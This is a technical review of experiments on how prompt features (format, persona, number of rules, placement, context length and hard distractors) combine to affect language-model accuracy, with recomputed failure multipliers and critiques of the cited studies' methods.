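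o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. It scores 59.8% at baseline and between 77% and 92% in every other cell. Jadhav and colleagues leave it out of the interaction analysis because each condition alone raises its accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Even three gains of 20 points would take the additive prediction to about 120%. In their view, a required format gives the model a template that complements its hidden reasoning.

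An error in measuring the baseline seems at least as likely. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* reports a score of 94.0% for o3-mini on HumanEval+, averaged over five runs. Those runs may have used more reasoning, but that seems unlikely to explain a 34-point difference.

The program that extracts the code is one possible cause of the failures. When the model answers freely, the program looks first for code fences (the Markdown marks around a block of code) and then for function definitions by their indentation. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, its reasoning models avoid Markdown by default when developers call them through the API. In *O3-mini does not format text in API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user rus1243mor complained that o3-mini returned code as plain text. If the search for function definitions often misses code without fences, correct answers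 count as failures. A JSON or XML instruction would prevent this by specifying where the model should put the code.

*Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar fault with o1-mini, an earlier reasoning model. Nearly 40% of its failures with plain prompts on the original HumanEval occurred because standard tools couldn't process the output. But o1-mini got 93.9% right, so these failures made up only about 2% of all answers (computed). Extraction would have to fail far more often to explain o3-mini's baseline. It also isn't obvious why a persona or an urgent tone alone would prevent extraction failures. Jadhav and colleagues recorded the extraction method for every answer, so a count for the baseline cell would largely settle whether extraction explains the result.

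GPT-4o-mini shows a milder version of the same pattern. It averages 71.7% in the three cells with neither a format instruction nor urgency, and 79.3% in the other 24 (computed). Its baseline of 73.8% is also lower than results published elsewhere. *ExecRepoBench* (2024), a benchmark for code completion, lists 84.8% for GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval+ and 86.0% for GPT-4o, whose baseline here is 79.3%. These comparisons are loose, since prompts and model versions may differ. If the measurement missed about six of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers at baseline and none elsewhere, that alone would account for all of its average residual.

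One possible explanation is the 512-token limit on answers from the four models without hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers to plain coding prompts averaged 369 tokens, so some probably exceeded 512. A format instruction may cut the explanation around the code and keep more answers within the limit. However, they found no GPT-4o answers that their tools failed to process. If the limit did matter, the interaction would come from the software as much as from the model, as with the unreadable answers on multiple-choice tests.

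### Differences between the model families

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the interaction to "architecture", meaning the difference between the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, because the smaller and larger models in each family behave alike. They suggest that GPT-4.1's training to follow instructions makes it more robust. That may be right, but two families provide little evidence for it. The GPT-4.1 models also start from higher baselines (87.2% and 89.6%), so separate conditions have less room to help and their gains have less room to overlap. With standard errors of several points, the gap between −4.2 for GPT-4o and +1.3 for GPT-4.1 could also be due to chance.

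The GPT-4.1 models also look steadier when variation is measured in accuracy points than when it is measured as a ratio of failure rates. Their accuracy varies by 6 to 7 points over the 27 cells, compared with 13 to 15 for the GPT-4o models. Their advantage in ratios is modest, since GPT-4.1 fails 1.67 times as often in its worst cell as in its best, and GPT-4o fails 2.05 times as often (computed).

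All five models are well behind the 2026 frontier. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* now directs developers to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is reason enough not to assume that the residuals apply to these newer models.

### CodePromptEval

Jadhav and colleagues write that earlier work left the interaction between such prompt features uncharacterized. That may be true of their three conditions, but a larger factorial experiment on code generation already existed. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) tested every combination of five additions to a prompt: two examples of inputs and outputs, a request to think step by step, a persona, the function's signature (its name and parameters), and a list of available packages. Their dataset, CodePromptEval, has 32 versions of each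 of 221 tasks from real Python projects. Khojah and colleagues ran every version three times on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small.

The effects were small. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 47.1%, with the step-by-step request alone, to 57.5%, with the signature and examples, so the worst of the 32 prompts produced 1.24 times as many failures as the best (computed). In a regression with interaction terms, the signature raised accuracy for all three models and the examples raised it for two. The persona had no significant effect. It also made little difference in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, where switching personas changed the averages of the four non-reasoning models by at most 1.7 points. The two studies come closest to agreeing on the persona, with a multiplier of about 1.

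Combining additions rarely helped. Khojah and colleagues think that the signature and the examples give the model much the same information about a function's inputs and outputs, so using both adds little. This overlap could account for part of GPT-4o-mini's residual. The results also hint at a crossover. The step-by-step request gave GPT-4o its worst result when used alone, but combining it with a signature worked marginally better than the signature alone, though the gain is too small to rely on.

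The wording of an addition could matter as much as its presence. When Khojah and colleagues first wrote that a function "uses the following packages", the models made errors by using packages that the function didn't need. The models made fewer of these errors when the sentence instead said that the function had access to the packages but did not necessarily use them. A table that lists one multiplier for "package list" would therefore have to include the exact wording used.

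The mix of tasks also limits the comparison. The models solved close to 90% of the tasks that needed only Python's standard library, but between 31% and 41% of those that depended on other code in the same class. If the models fail many of the harder tasks whatever the prompt, those tasks pull the multipliers toward 1. HumanEval+ problems are self-contained, so a prompt feature is more likely to affect whether a model solves them. The difference between a 1.24-fold range for GPT-4o in one study and a 2.05-fold range in the other may be due as much to the tasks as to the prompts.

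## Text format, number of instructions and context length

The prompts in the coding experiments were short and contained few instructions. Real system prompts (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's message) can contain dozens of rules, and a model may have to find its answer in hundreds of pages of text. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested how format effects change as the number of rules or the length of the context grows. The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026 and has not been peer reviewed, though Eliav has released the code, test material and raw outputs.

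Each of the two experiments crosses format with either number of instructions or context length, although Eliav describes them as crossing all three. No cell has both 80 rules and 128,000 tokens of context, so the experiments can't show whether number of instructions and context length interact.

Both experiments present the same content in four formats: Markdown with headings and bold labels, plain text with the same lines but no markup, flowing prose, and a Markdown table. The five models are Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which Eliav ran with reasoning switched off.

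### From 10 to 160 rules

In the first experiment, the model writes a short essay that must follow 10 to 160 rules. Five rules are always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, an opening word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others require or forbid particular words. A program checks every rule. Eliav also varied whether the rules were in the system prompt or the user's message, and collected 20 essays per model for each combination of rule count, format and placement. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule, averaged over formats and placements.

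| | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only about four of the 800 essays were perfect (computed). Eliav correctly stresses that this happened in every format, but when almost no essays are perfect in any format, the result is not evidence that format stops mattering. Kutomanov (2026) makes the same criticism in *Instruction Capacity*, writing that the share of perfect essays "distinguishes nothing" over the second half of the range.

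The multipliers at 80 rules are equally uninformative about how well a model handles extra rules. Going from 10 to 80 rules multiplies failures by 16 for Sonnet 5 and by only 2.4 for Qwen 27B (computed), but Qwen's multiplier is smaller because its failure rate is already 41% at 10 rules.

The share of answers that follow every instruction drops sharply as instructions are added, partly because small error rates compound. A model that follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of 80 rules 45% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that accuracy on individual instructions stayed fairly stable as instructions were added, while the share of answers that satisfied all of them fell steadily. Kutomanov quotes that study's figures for GPT-4o with ten instructions as 85% for each instruction and 21% for all ten. If failures were independent, the rate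 for all ten would be 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%.

Having more rules to break doesn't fully explain Eliav's results. If the rules were equally hard and independent, Sonnet 5's scores would correspond to a failure rate per rule of 0.6% with 10 rules, 1.4% with 20 and 3.5% with 40 (computed). The rate rises even though the average rule gets easier, because the five permanent rules are harder than the others and make up a smaller share of a longer list. If the rate had stayed at 3.5%, about nine of Sonnet 5's 160 essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were.

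Kutomanov doubts that this decline measures a limit of the model. All the rules apply to the same essay, so each new rule leaves fewer ways to satisfy the others. In one of Kutomanov's examples from earlier work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, and 2% of the time alongside five other style rules. It is unclear how much of that drop comes from the model and how much from the harder task. The number of rules is not a pure condition as defined here, because adding rules also changes the task.

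To avoid this problem, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of words to replace, so that each rule applied to its own part of the answer. The model could follow about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the text had the highest density of words to replace. The effect of adding rules therefore depended on this density, even though each rule applied separately.

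The number of rules at which models stop giving perfect answers also depends on the kind of rule. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, added if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. The pass rates of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 approached zero with 20 rules.

### System prompt or user message

No essay followed every rule when there were 160, so Eliav measured the effect of placement by the share of rules each model followed. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised this share by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

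Eliav counts four of these five effects as statistically distinguishable from zero, but the smallest of the four, at 1.8 points, probably should not count. Each placement has 80 essays per model, with 160 rule checks per essay. An interval narrow enough to detect a 1.8-point effect requires treating the 12,800 checks as independent (computed), but they are not, because an essay that breaks off early can miss dozens of required words at once. The effects for Haiku and Gemini are several times larger and have opposite signs, which is enough to rule out a single placement multiplier for all models.

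Format also affected Gemini Flash more than the other models. At 80 rules, the share it followed was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. The differences for the other four models were at most 2.5 points. Eliav found that many of the affected responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's hidden check of the rules. Gemini's 8.7-point placement effect is an average over all four formats, so the missing essays may account for some of it.

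Like the unreadable answers on multiple-choice tests, these failures might disappear with a software change, here to how Google separates the model's reasoning from its answer. Failure counts for other models already depend on how Eliav scored the responses. In 43 flagged Qwen responses, a complete essay appeared inside leaked planning text or was repeated word for word, and Eliav extracted and scored the essay. Some of those responses would be failures in a deployment that passes on the raw output.

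Placement also matters when a prompt has few constraints. Mu and colleagues put up to three constraints either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. The failure rates below are the share of answers that broke at least one constraint under strict scoring. Each multiplier is the factor by which the failure rate changes when the constraints move from the user's message to the system prompt. Both figures are computed from the published accuracies.

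| | User message | System prompt | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.2% | 27.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 21.9% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, basic training mix | 46.6% | 49.1% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, improved training mix | 44.0% | 40.4% | 0.9 |

The last two rows compare two versions of a small model that Mu and colleagues trained. The improved training mix cut failures by 8.7 points when the constraints were in the system prompt but by only 2.6 when they were in the user's message, so the system prompt went from the worse placement to the better one. The reversal is small, but it shows that retraining can change a placement multiplier even when the prompt stays the same.

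Whether an agent's guidelines work better in the system prompt or the user's message can depend on whether failed tasks or errors are counted. *SCOPE* (2025) tested an agent with guidelines on GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants with tools. With the guidelines in the system prompt, the agent solved 46.1% of the tasks and made 1,461 errors along the way. With the guidelines in the user's message, it solved 41.2% and made 1,000 errors. Using the system prompt therefore led to 8% fewer failed tasks but 46% more errors (computed). *SCOPE* suggests that placing guidelines in the user's message makes the agent follow them too strictly and stop early. However, the gap in solved tasks is small, at eight tasks if the set has 165, as the percentages imply.

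### Plain text and prose at long context

The second experiment asks questions about an invented world, the Book of Veyra. A program generated its 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures from random tables, so no model can have learned the facts in training. Each has a unique name and a few attributes, such as a system's star and discoverer. The model receives between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of this text and has to answer a question about it, such as which star is in a given system. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash could take the two longest contexts, so the other three models were tested only up to 128,000 tokens.

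Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these recall questions correctly in every format. Above that, accuracy differed between formats. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku scored 38.3% with plain text and 86.7% with prose. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 scored 86.7% with plain text and 66.7% with prose. The table gives the failures out of 60 answers and the multiplier for plain text compared with prose (computed from the accuracies).

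| | Failures with plain text | Failures with prose | Multiplier for plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, 128,000 tokens | 37 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 8 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Gemini Flash, 256,000 tokens | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Gemini Flash, 512,000 tokens | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

Plain text produces more failures than prose for Haiku at 128,000 tokens but fewer for Sonnet 5 at 512,000, which is a crossover interaction. Pooling the two cells gives a multiplier of 1.6 (computed), which is far too low for Haiku and wrongly implies that plain text increases failures for Sonnet 5.

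Those two cells differ in both model and length, so either difference could explain the reversal. For Sonnet 5, the multiplier falls from 4.5 to 0.4 when the context doubles from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. This suggests that length alone can reverse the effect, although the first ratio is based on only eleven failures.

A multiplier can't be estimated at short lengths, because no format has more than one failure in 60 answers. If the true failure rate were 1%, Eliav would need about 5,000 independent answers per format to collect 50 failures in each, and chance could still move the ratio by a factor of about 1.5 either way (computed). An analyst who tested only short contexts would reasonably conclude that format makes little difference, and would miss its large effect on Haiku at 128,000 tokens.

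How much a longer context multiplies failures depends on format in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, Haiku fails at most one recall question in 60. Doubling the context to 128,000 tokens multiplies its failures by at least 37 with plain text, but perhaps by as little as 8 with prose (computed).

Eliav preregistered two predictions. The first was that Markdown, tables and plain text would all beat prose by about the same amount, and the second was that tables would differ from Markdown and plain text. Neither held. Prose tied for the best format for Haiku at 128,000 tokens and was the best for Sonnet 5 at 256,000. Eliav proposes instead that the gaps between formats grow as a model approaches its "effective" context limit. This fits the data but is hard to test, because the only sign of the effective limit is the fall in accuracy. Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash both have an advertised limit of a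 million tokens.

### Questions and token counts

The 60 answers in each cell come from 20 questions, each asked three times. If a model tends to repeat its answers, the 60 give little more information than 20 would. Haiku's gap of 48 points between plain text and prose is about 3.6 standard errors from zero even if the repeats add nothing. Sonnet 5's gap of 20 points in the other direction is between 1.5 and 2.7 standard errors from zero, depending on how much the repeats add. These calculations treat the formats as independent. Eliav also chose the cells in the table for their visible gaps. Sonnet 5's reversal is therefore less certain than the size of Haiku's problem with plain text.

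Scores at different context lengths are also hard to compare, because each length has its own 20 questions and one set may be harder than another. As a check, Eliav drew 20 questions from the shortest context and asked them at every length. Gemini's score with Markdown rose from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but on the fixed questions it was close to 100% at both lengths, so the apparent improvement came from the change of questions. Eliav says that the change in Gemini's format ranking between these lengths passes the same check, but this is hard to accept because Markdown's rise from last place to first was part of that change. Gemini's multipliers of 0.5 and 2.0 mean very little, because each cell has only two to six failures.

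The fixed questions remove differences in difficulty, but they probably understate how much length hurts recall in general. Each longer context begins with the text of the shorter ones, so the answers to these questions always lie in roughly the first 2,000 tokens and never in the middle of a long context. Kutomanov, reviewing earlier work, notes that models find facts most easily at the very beginning or end of a text.

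Eliav kept the facts identical across formats, but prose needs about 22% more tokens than plain text, Markdown 26% and a table 37%. In the largest context, the plain version has about 374,000 tokens, the prose version 457,000 and the table version 512,000. Sonnet 5's better score with plain text could partly reflect the shorter text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the table version is the longest and still scored 81.7%, compared with 66.7% for both prose and Markdown. Haiku's result is more striking given these lengths, since its worst format was the shortest.

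No single experiment can fully separate the effect of format from that of context length. If every format presents the same facts, the token counts differ. Matching token counts instead leaves the more verbose formats with fewer facts that could confuse the model. Running both versions would show how much the format multiplier depends on whether facts or tokens are matched.

### Refusals and invented answers

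Recall questions have an answer in the text. Eliav also asked the model to confirm false statements, for example that a star is 500 thousand kilometers wide when the text gives 412 thousand. A third kind of question asks for a fact that the text doesn't contain, so the correct response is to say that the information is missing.

Models seldom accepted the false facts. In the worst condition, Qwen 35B agreed with 5 out of 60. As the context grew, the models instead refused to answer more often, even though the text contained the true value.

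| Refusals on false-fact questions | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | – | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

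Eliav describes this as a sharp rise in every model. The rise is clearest in Haiku and Sonnet 5 but modest in Qwen 35B, and in Gemini the figure drops back at the longest context.

At 64,000 tokens, Haiku refuses 70% of the false-fact questions but answers at least 98% of the recall questions correctly, so its refusals can't all come from an inability to find facts in a text of that length. Because of these refusals, the multiplier for context length also depends on the kind of question. Going from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens barely changes Haiku's failure rate on recall questions but raises it to at least 70% on false-fact questions.

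Refusals affect the format comparison too. About three quarters of Sonnet 5's failures on recall with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were refusals, leaving roughly 5 wrong answers in 60 (computed). The multipliers for plain text and prose combine both kinds of failure. If a wrong answer does far more harm than a refusal, an analyst would want separate multipliers, since a format could raise the rate of one and lower the rate of the other.

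On questions about missing facts, no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. But a refusal counts as correct, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly, as Eliav acknowledges. For Haiku at 128,000 tokens, the lack of invented answers may be weak evidence that the model checked the text. The result is stronger evidence at 2,000 tokens, where most of the models hardly ever refused the false-fact questions.

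Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on documents that a program generated from known facts. Some questions asked about missing details or about things that appear nowhere in the documents. At 32,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 1.2% of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could handle that length exceeded 10%. One large Qwen model invented more than 20% at 32,000 tokens, whereas Eliav's two Qwen models invented none at up to 128,000. The two studies used different models and different questions, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

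Longer context can make models less likely to decline questions they should decline. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked 1,500 questions about patients whose medical records didn't contain the answers. Haiku correctly declined 99.4% of them when it saw only the last visit and 90.7% when it saw the full record, a failure rate about 15 times as high (computed). The other three models also declined less often with the full record than with only the last visit. But with no record, Haiku answered every question.

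## Distractors and context length

In Eliav's experiment, the longer contexts also contained more distractors, so either the length or the distractors could have caused the drop in recall.

Earlier studies mostly looked at distractors or context length separately. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant statements to arithmetic problems, and models solved fewer of them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that models use information better when it is at the start or end of a context than in the middle. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts hurt performance even when the model can retrieve what it needs. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) reported that the two interact, with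 distractors hurting performance more as the context grows.

### Hard distractors at six lengths

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied both the distractors and the context length. The model answers a question from a context in which one "gold" passage contains the answer. A *hard distractor* is a Wikipedia passage that a keyword search returns for the question but that doesn't contain the answer. The rest of the context is either random Wikipedia passages or easy filler, which repeats text such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The share of hard distractors takes 12 values from 0 to 100%, and the context takes six lengths from 4,000 (4K) to 128,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues ran four models on four sets of questions, with 200 questions for each combination of conditions, and shuffled the passages so that position would not favor any kind of passage.

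Accuracy fell quickly with the first few hard distractors and slowly after that. To measure this, Gao and colleagues define the *drop ratio*:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If accuracy fell in a straight line, the ratio would be 0.1. The reported ratio for Qwen2.5 7B at 128K is 0.58 on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, with easy filler. The published accuracies (68.0%, 45.5% and 32.5%) give 0.63, which is also far from 0.1. The reported 0.58 results if the last figure is the accuracy at 90% hard distractors.

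For Llama 3.2 1B on the same questions, the drop ratio also changes with context length, from 0.32 at 4K tokens to 0.82 at 128K (computed). Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so 10% of the passages is about three hard distractors at 4K and about a hundred at 128K.

### The same table on three scales

Llama 3.2 1B's accuracies on Natural Questions show how much the choice of scale matters. The figures below, computed from the published accuracies, compare 80% hard distractors with none.

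| | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, easy filler only | 24.0% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| Failure rate, 80% hard | 40.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Increase in points | 16.0 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| Multiplier | 1.67 | 2.35 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 6.19 | 5.55 | 7.30 | 3.21 | 3.95 |
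| Multiplier with random filler | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Odds ratio with random filler | 2.13 | 2.38 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.39 |

An experimenter who tested only the shortest and longest contexts with easy filler would conclude that the effects of context length and hard distractors multiply. Hard distractors multiply the failure rate by 1.67 at 4K and by 1.71 at 128K. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a 74% failure rate for the long context with hard distractors, close to the observed 76%. Adding the percentage-point increases predicts 60.5%, and multiplying the odds ratios predicts 63%.

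Results at the lengths in between contradict this. At 32K, multiplying predicts a 57% failure rate and the other two methods predict 50% and 52%, but the model fails 79% of the time. The failure rate with hard distractors has already reached 74% at 8K and barely changes after that, while the rate with easy filler keeps rising, which lowers the ratio again. The two ends match because the failure rate is approaching its limit of 100%, which means that no condition at 128K could have a multiplier above 2.25.

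With 200 questions per cell, the multiplier at 4K could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.3, so the difference between 4K and 32K could be due to chance when measured as a ratio. When measured in percentage points or odds, however, the difference is about four standard errors.

With random filler at 128K, hard distractors multiply failures by only 1.09, because the model already fails 69.5% of the time without them. The effect of length also depends on the filler. Without hard distractors, going from 4K to 128K multiplies failures by 1.85 with easy filler and by 2.8 with random filler. A table of multipliers would have to specify the filler in any "long context" row.

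(One entry elsewhere in the published tables is probably a misprint. Qwen2.5 7B has 91.0% accuracy on PopQA at 128K with random filler only, but 74.5% at 64K, and 41.0% at 128K once 1% of the passages are hard.)

### The larger models

Llama 3.2 1B is the smallest of the four models, and its high failure rates make much of the interaction hard to see. The next table gives averages across all four question sets, with easy filler (computed).

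| | 4K, no hard | 4K, 80% hard | 128K, no hard | 128K, 80% hard | Multiplier at 4K | Multiplier at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% | 76.3% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 15.0% | 13.8% | 35.9% | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5% | 24.8% | 24.1% | 69.3% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 5.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 20.6% | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The multiplier is about 2 for all four models at 4K. At 128K, it ranges from 1.9 to 3.9 and is highest for the model with the fewest failures. The increase with length is well beyond chance for the two Qwen models and less certain for Llama 3.1 8B.

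Qwen3-Next shows the interaction most clearly. Its failure rate barely changes with context length when the filler is easy (5.4% and 5.3%), but doubles with length when 80% of the passages are hard. Combining the separate effects of length and distractors predicts a failure rate of about 9.5% for long contexts with hard passages, whether by adding percentage points, multiplying failure rates or multiplying odds. That is less than half of the observed 20.6%.

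With random filler, whether hard distractors and context length interact for Qwen3-Next again depends on whether their effects are assumed to add or multiply. The failure rate with both is 22.8%, compared with predictions of 14.6% from adding the separate effects and 17.5% from multiplying them (computed). The excess over the additive prediction is more than three standard errors, but the excess over the multiplicative prediction could be chance.

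Grading errors make the multipliers for Qwen3-Next, the best model, too low. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and when Gao and colleagues checked 400 of its grades by hand, they found 17 correct answers marked wrong. If grading errors added two percentage points to Qwen3-Next's failure rate in every cell, its true multipliers would be 2.3 and 5.7 instead of 1.8 and 3.9.

### The attention formula

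Gao and colleagues explain the steep early drop through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The model gives each earlier token a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The weight on the gold passage is therefore its share of the total:

α = G / (G + W + H + O)

G is the contribution of the gold passage, W that of the weaker filler, H that of the hard distractors, and O that of everything else, such as the question. Suppose that the gold passage has T_g tokens, each with score z. There are T_d distractor tokens, a share p of them hard. Filler tokens score lower than gold tokens by a margin Δe, and hard distractor tokens by a smaller margin Δh. The T_o other tokens have a margin Δo. Then

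G = T_g × e^z

W = (1 − p) × T_d × e^(z − Δe)

H = p × T_d × e^(z − Δh)

O = T_o × e^(z − Δo)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by G removes z and leaves

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a = (T_d/T_g) × e^(−Δe), b = (T_d/T_g) × e^(−Δh) and c = (T_o/T_g) × e^(−Δo). The paper's own version omits T_g from all three. This leaves the formula's form unchanged but makes a, b and c over a hundred times too large.

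The denominator increases linearly with p, so its reciprocal falls steeply at first and then levels off. This would explain why the first hard distractors harm performance most.

Both a and b are proportional to T_d, the amount of distractor text. The denominator term p(b − a) therefore multiplies the hard share p by the length of the context, so the effect of each on attention depends on the other.

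To check the margins, Gao and colleagues measured scores in "retrieval heads", the 1–2% of a model's attention heads that fetch relevant text from the context. They used 50 questions to identify these heads and another 150 questions to measure the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, gold tokens scored 7 to 10 above easy filler and 2 to 3 above hard distractors. The average gap between the two margins was 5.83, so a hard distractor token gets about 340 times as much attention as a filler token (e^5.83). When 10% of the distractors are hard, they get about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors.

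With typical values from these measurements (margins of 8.5 and 2.5), passages of 125 tokens, and the other tokens left out, the formula gives these weights on the gold passage (computed):

| Hard distractors | 4K | 128K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 83% |
| 10% | 79% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.5% |

Raising the share of hard distractors from 0 to 80% reduces attention on the gold passage by a factor of 3 at 4K tokens and by a factor of more than 50 at 128K. The formula also predicts a steeper early drop in longer contexts, as observed for Llama 3.2 1B.

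The formula can't be used to predict failure rates because it describes attention, and a model can answer correctly with little attention on the right passage. Llama 3.1 8B still answers 62.5% of Natural Questions correctly in the cell where the formula gives a weight of 1.5%. The margins also vary, and the gap between them shrinks from 8.0 when 1% of distractors are hard to 4.1 when 90% are. Gao and colleagues also changed the softmax temperature to sharpen attention toward the highest-scoring tokens. This should have helped if the formula fully explained the errors, but accuracy got worse at every share of hard distractors. They suspect that the change disrupted a model trained without it, which is plausible but leaves the causal role of attention untested.

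### Share or number of distractors

With easy filler, a is small (about 0.2 at 128K with the values above), so the weight on the gold passage depends almost entirely on the number of hard distractors, whatever the context length. Failure rates computed from the published accuracies allow a rough test. About 100 hard passages correspond to a share of 80% at 16K, 40% at 32K, 20% at 64K and 10% at 128K. Qwen3-Next's failure rates on Natural Questions in these four cells are 13.5%, 16.5%, 15.5% and 15.5%. Its failure rate hardly rises with length when the number of hard passages is fixed, though it does rise when their share is fixed.

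For this model, then, much of the interaction comes from describing the distractors by their share rather than their number. If the table of multipliers had a row for "100 hard distractors" instead of "80% hard distractors", it might not need a correction for length. The same comparison for Qwen2.5 7B gives 38%, 47%, 38% and 54.5%, so the number of distractors doesn't explain everything.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, also argue that the number of competing passages matters more than raw length. Their theorem concerns the strongest distractor, whereas the formula above uses average scores. If each of N distractors has a random score with chance q of staying below a dangerous level, the chance that they all do is q to the power N. This chance shrinks toward zero as N grows, unless the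 gold passage's advantage grows too. The theorem assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, which Ghaffari and colleagues accept is a simplification.

### Shorter contexts after filtering

In a deployed system, removing distractors also shortens the context. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the benefit of fewer distractors from the benefit of a shorter context, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One series began at 131K tokens with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and they removed only hard distractors. The other began with the proportions reversed, and they removed only random passages. Both series ended at 27K tokens.

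Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series until the context was down to 47K tokens. The first series pulled ahead only at the end, when 3% of its distractors were hard. In a further test, Gao and colleagues shortened the context while keeping the hard share at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three curves largely overlapped. They conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes from the shorter context.

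This is hard to reconcile with their formula. In the series that removed only random passages, the hard distractors stayed at about 26,000 tokens (computed from the published proportions). If hard distractors dominate the competition for attention, removing the random passages should barely help, yet it helped about as much as removing the hard distractors. Perhaps random Wikipedia passages compete for attention far more than repeated filler does, but Gao and colleagues report margins only for easy filler and hard distractors, not for random passages. Or length may do harm in some way other than this competition, as Du and colleagues' title suggests.

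When 20% to 80% of the distractors are hard, a multiplier for length would carry over from one share of hard distractors to another, because the share makes little difference in that range. But the range excludes the first few percent, where most of the drop in performance happens.

### Same-template distractors

Ghaffari and colleagues kept the length fixed and changed the kind of distractor. The model had to find one record among 300, in about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors with unrelated filler, with records about other attributes in the same domain, or with records whose names resembled the right one. When all the records shared the same template but described different entities, its accuracy fell to 88.9%. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 96.7%. (A third model, Gemma 3 12B, fell to about 85%, but its provider rejected 96% of the requests.)

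Surprisingly, similar names did less harm than a shared template, which suggests that "hard distractor" covers several conditions with different effects. Descriptions in a long tool list also tend to share a template.

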